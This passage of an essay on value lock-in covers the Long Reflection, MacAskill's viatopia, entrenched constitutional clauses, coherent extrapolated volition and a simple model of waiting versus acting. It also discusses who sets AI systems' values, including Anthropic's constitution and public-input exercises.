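MacAskill now treats the Long Reflection as one version of a broader idea. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes a viatopia as a society that is well placed to reach an excellent future, even though its members don't yet know what that future looks like. A teenager can likewise see the point of a good education before she knows what career she wants. A viatopia would keep many futures possible and help better arguments win, but it would also need to be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

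In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill writes that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should push towards values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes this passage and criticises him for paying little attention to conscience. The criticism has some force, because someone who believes God has already revealed how to live can't treat that revelation as one hypothesis among many. An exploratory society could let her worship and preach, but she might reasonably see its commitment to endless exploration as a rival belief system.

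Some critics doubt that anyone could carry out the plan in the right order. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* points out that removing the danger of nuclear war might require a new geopolitical order, and that whether to create one is the kind of decision the reflection is supposed to consider. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress.

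Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias' *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* that the reflection might never end. People would get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could always veto it. He accepts, however, that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. That is fairly close to what Ord wants if the delays cover only a few decisions, but much less so if they last for centuries.

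### Fixing a minimum

If a society leaves all its values open to change, a tyrant could take power and end that openness. One response is to make a few protections permanent, such as basic rights or a ban on dictatorship, before anyone can impose something worse.

Fear of worse values gives everyone a reason to lock in their own first, whatever those values are. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill notes that failing to lock in your values can look morally reckless, since a fascist regime might take over later. A fascist could use the same reasoning to lock in fascism before liberal democrats took over. A ban on dictatorship has a better claim to be permanent than most values because people who agree on little else have reason to want it. A socialist and a conservative, for example, would each lose badly if the other could silence them forever.

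Germany has tried to protect some values from later change. In 1933 its parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws on its own. The vote met the two-thirds requirement for changing the constitution, though the Nazis had arrested or intimidated many opponents. West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 therefore forbids any amendment that would affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the federal system. But its last article allows the German people to replace it with a new constitution that they freely adopt. Lawyers disagree about whether the protected principles would limit that choice.

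Thomas Jefferson took the opposite view in a 1789 letter to James Madison, which MacAskill quotes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Jefferson wrote that "the earth belongs always to the living generation", and that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. He based this number on mortality tables, which implied that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in slightly under 19 years. He thought a right to repeal old laws was not enough, because factions and corrupt representatives could block repeal even when most people wanted it.

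Madison replied that a government that kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age, and that the country might have no government between one constitution and the next. He also argued that some debts were fair to pass on, because later generations would benefit from what the money had bought.

More than 70 years later, the United States came close to entrenching slavery. In 1861, hoping to prevent a civil war, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government any power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. Too few states ratified it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have allowed for the possibility that they were wrong, and that fighting a disastrous war was better than making such a policy permanent.

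The German clauses and the Corwin Amendment use much the same legal device, but they differ in how far the people they might harm can object. People who think Germany's protected principles are unjust can still vote and publish criticism of them, although the Constitutional Court has banned two parties for working against them. Enslaved people had no vote, and the amendment would have made it harder for anyone else to free them. A permanent rule is therefore easier to defend if it protects its victims' ability to object, although their objections may still be ignored.

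Even a good minimum set of permanent values would need people to interpret it. German judges have to decide what dignity requires in cases the drafters never considered, much as the million-year government's judge has to decide whether a floor is land. Enough such rulings could lock in much more than the original short list of protections.

### Fixing a procedure

People could instead make the rules for changing their values permanent and leave the values themselves open. A democratic constitution does this when it lets a majority, or a large majority, revise almost anything. MacAskill argues that a good way of reasoning about ethics is easier to find than a good set of moral views. People who start with a slightly wrong method may use it to discover the mistake, but they will probably want to preserve values that are slightly wrong.

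But a procedure can keep values open to change only if the people who use it are open to change. If parents or the state had edited every citizen to be obedient, honest elections could keep producing the same result. Bad procedures can also persist. Many countries still have each voter choose one candidate and elect whoever gets the most votes, though many researchers think there are better ways to vote. MacAskill suggests that such rules are hard to change because any change would shift power.

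In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a more ambitious procedure called coherent extrapolated volition. A powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and it would act only where these idealised wishes agreed. For example, a slave-owner in 1850 might have rejected slavery if he had understood the lives of the people he owned. The AI would follow that idealised wish, even if he still insisted that slavery was right.

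This approach is attractive because nobody has to write down the correct values in advance. But the designers would still have to decide whose wishes count, including whether those of animals or future people do, and how much to change people while idealising them. Two reasonable designs could give different answers. If people's idealised wishes differed as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the AI might find very little agreement to act on. Its conclusions would also be hard to check. If it reported that we would all support something we now find horrifying, we might not be able to tell whether it had reached a moral insight or malfunctioned.

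All three proposals require locking something in. A long reflection needs rules against ending it early, a minimum needs enforcement, and a procedure must prevent people from abolishing it through the procedure itself. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. In a passage quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he writes that people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

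Ord considers the principle that we should lock in only the minimisation of lock-in. He thinks people could improve on it by making dangerous choices slow or difficult instead of impossible, perhaps by requiring a very large majority. Suppose a basic right could be abolished only by 70% of voters in two referendums held 20 years apart. If a panic produced such a majority in one year out of 20, and panics were independent, both votes would fall in panics only once in 400 attempts. A lasting majority could still abolish the right, but if the right turned out to be a mistake, people would have to live with it for at least another 20 years.

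### Whether to act now or wait

Suppose a group can fix a society's values today, with a 50% chance of choosing the right ones. If it waits and reflects, the chance rises to 80%, but there is a chance *q* that someone else will impose bad values first. Waiting leads to the right values with probability 0.8 × (1 − *q*), so it is better only if

0.8 × (1 − *q*) > 0.5, which means *q* < 37.5%.

Risks add up over time. At 1% a year, *q* would exceed 37.5% after about 47 years. A 10,000-year reflection would be justified only if the yearly risk were below about 1 in 21,000.

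The example assumes that all wrong values are equally worthless and all choices are final. Each row of the table changes one assumption. The right values are worth 100 and wrong ones are worth 0 unless noted otherwise.

| What changes | Waiting is better if *q* is below |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% |
| The group's own mistaken values would still be worth 60 | 13% |
| The values someone else imposed would be worth 30 | 60% |
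| The values someone else imposed would be worth −50 | 23% |
| People could later correct half of the group's own mistakes | 17% |
| The group is already 95% likely to be right, and waiting raises this to 99% | 4% |

The last row supports permanently fixing the few values a society is very sure of and waiting on the rest. But the society has to base that decision on its actual chance of being right, which may be lower than it believes. Many supporters of the Corwin Amendment would probably have put their own chance at 95%.

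The example also leaves out compromise. A group that promised its rivals a secure share of power might reduce *q*, because the rivals would have less reason to strike first. MacAskill makes a similar point about a race to superintelligence between the US and China. If AI made the world extremely rich, a guaranteed 80% of the gains would be much better for the US than an 80% chance of everything and a 20% chance of nothing.

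*q* also depends on what people believe about it. If two groups each expect the other to impose its values soon, both will hurry to do so first, and their fears will come true. Leaders who wanted to entrench themselves would have a strong reason to exaggerate the danger from others.

### Who decides what AI systems value?

Unelected employees of a few companies already decide how AI systems should answer moral questions from hundreds of millions of people. Newspaper editors are also unelected, but readers usually know the political line the editors have chosen and can buy another paper. People may not notice the values behind a chatbot's advice, and the leading chatbots may share many of those values.

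The question becomes more serious if AI systems gain real power. MacAskill argues that whoever builds superintelligence will have to decide whom it obeys or which constitution it follows. The obvious default is to let the project's governing board make the final decision whenever the constitution is unclear or needs changing. If superintelligence gave the project control of the world, a company's rules for its board could become something like a world constitution.

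Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models combines parts of all three answers. Anthropic writes that parts of the document will probably look wrong later and that it plans to revise them. It wants Claude to treat moral questions as open and to be wary of making the world less diverse. The constitution also lists a few things Claude must never do, including helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

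For now, Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct or retrain it. If the company's official processes became seriously corrupt, Claude should stop helping but not resist through deception or sabotage. This limits the damage if Claude's judgement is bad. It also means that corrupt managers could retrain the model until it obeyed them, so the protection depends on other people. Anthropic can also change the document without anyone else's consent.

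Since 2025, OpenAI has told its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. This is difficult because developers still have to decide which questions deserve a balanced answer and which have a correct one, and even giving equal space to both sides of a debate about slavery would be a moral choice.

AI companies have experimented with asking the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an experimental model. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in various countries and changed parts of its Model Spec in response. Such exercises can reveal objections that engineers missed, but the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to accept. The exercises would give the public more authority if the companies had to follow the results, or at least explain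 publicly why they didn't.

MacAskill doubts that companies will build AI that is uncertain about ethics and tries to find out what is really good. He expects them to prefer predictable judgements close to the status quo, since controversial ones are bad for business. On paper, Anthropic's document goes against this prediction. It is harder to know whether Anthropic's models would say something true but unpopular if doing so lost the company customers.

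### Expiry dates, dispersed power and delay

Most of the safeguards MacAskill proposes in the Forethought essay on improving the future are ways to avoid deciding too much too soon. He expects many of his proposals to turn out misguided or even harmful. One safeguard is to give major new laws and institutions an expiry date, perhaps after 20 years, so that they lapse unless people renew them. If AI made history move much faster, they could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the US to join.

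Expiry dates seem well suited to questions that nobody yet understands, such as what rights AI systems should have. They are less suitable for limits on rulers. If a ban on dictatorship lapsed every 20 years, a would-be dictator would only have to block its renewal. Jefferson's rule therefore works best for policies, while the protections that let people change those policies are better made permanent, as in Germany.

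MacAskill also wants to disperse power. Armies could buy AI systems from several suppliers, different branches of government could oversee them, and several democracies could share control of AGI development or of the chips it needs. He acknowledges an argument for concentrating power instead. Suppose the future is good only if two big decisions are both made correctly. If two people each made one decision independently, with a 50% chance of getting it right, both would succeed 25% of the time, while a single person who got either both right or both wrong would succeed 50% of the time. This favours a single wise ruler, but only if people can identify one, and MacAskill warns that anyone who concludes they are the right person should distrust that conclusion. A single ruler who gets everything wrong may also leave nobody able to correct the mistakes.

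His remaining safeguard is to delay decisions that may be irreversible. Slowing all AI development would postpone many of them at once, but each country might fear that the other would secretly speed up. Delaying space settlement looks easier for now. MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new space laws or treaties that would require international agreement before anyone could travel beyond the solar system or own anything there. He thinks the clause might meet little opposition today, because the governments and companies involved don't expect to settle space rapidly in the next few decades.
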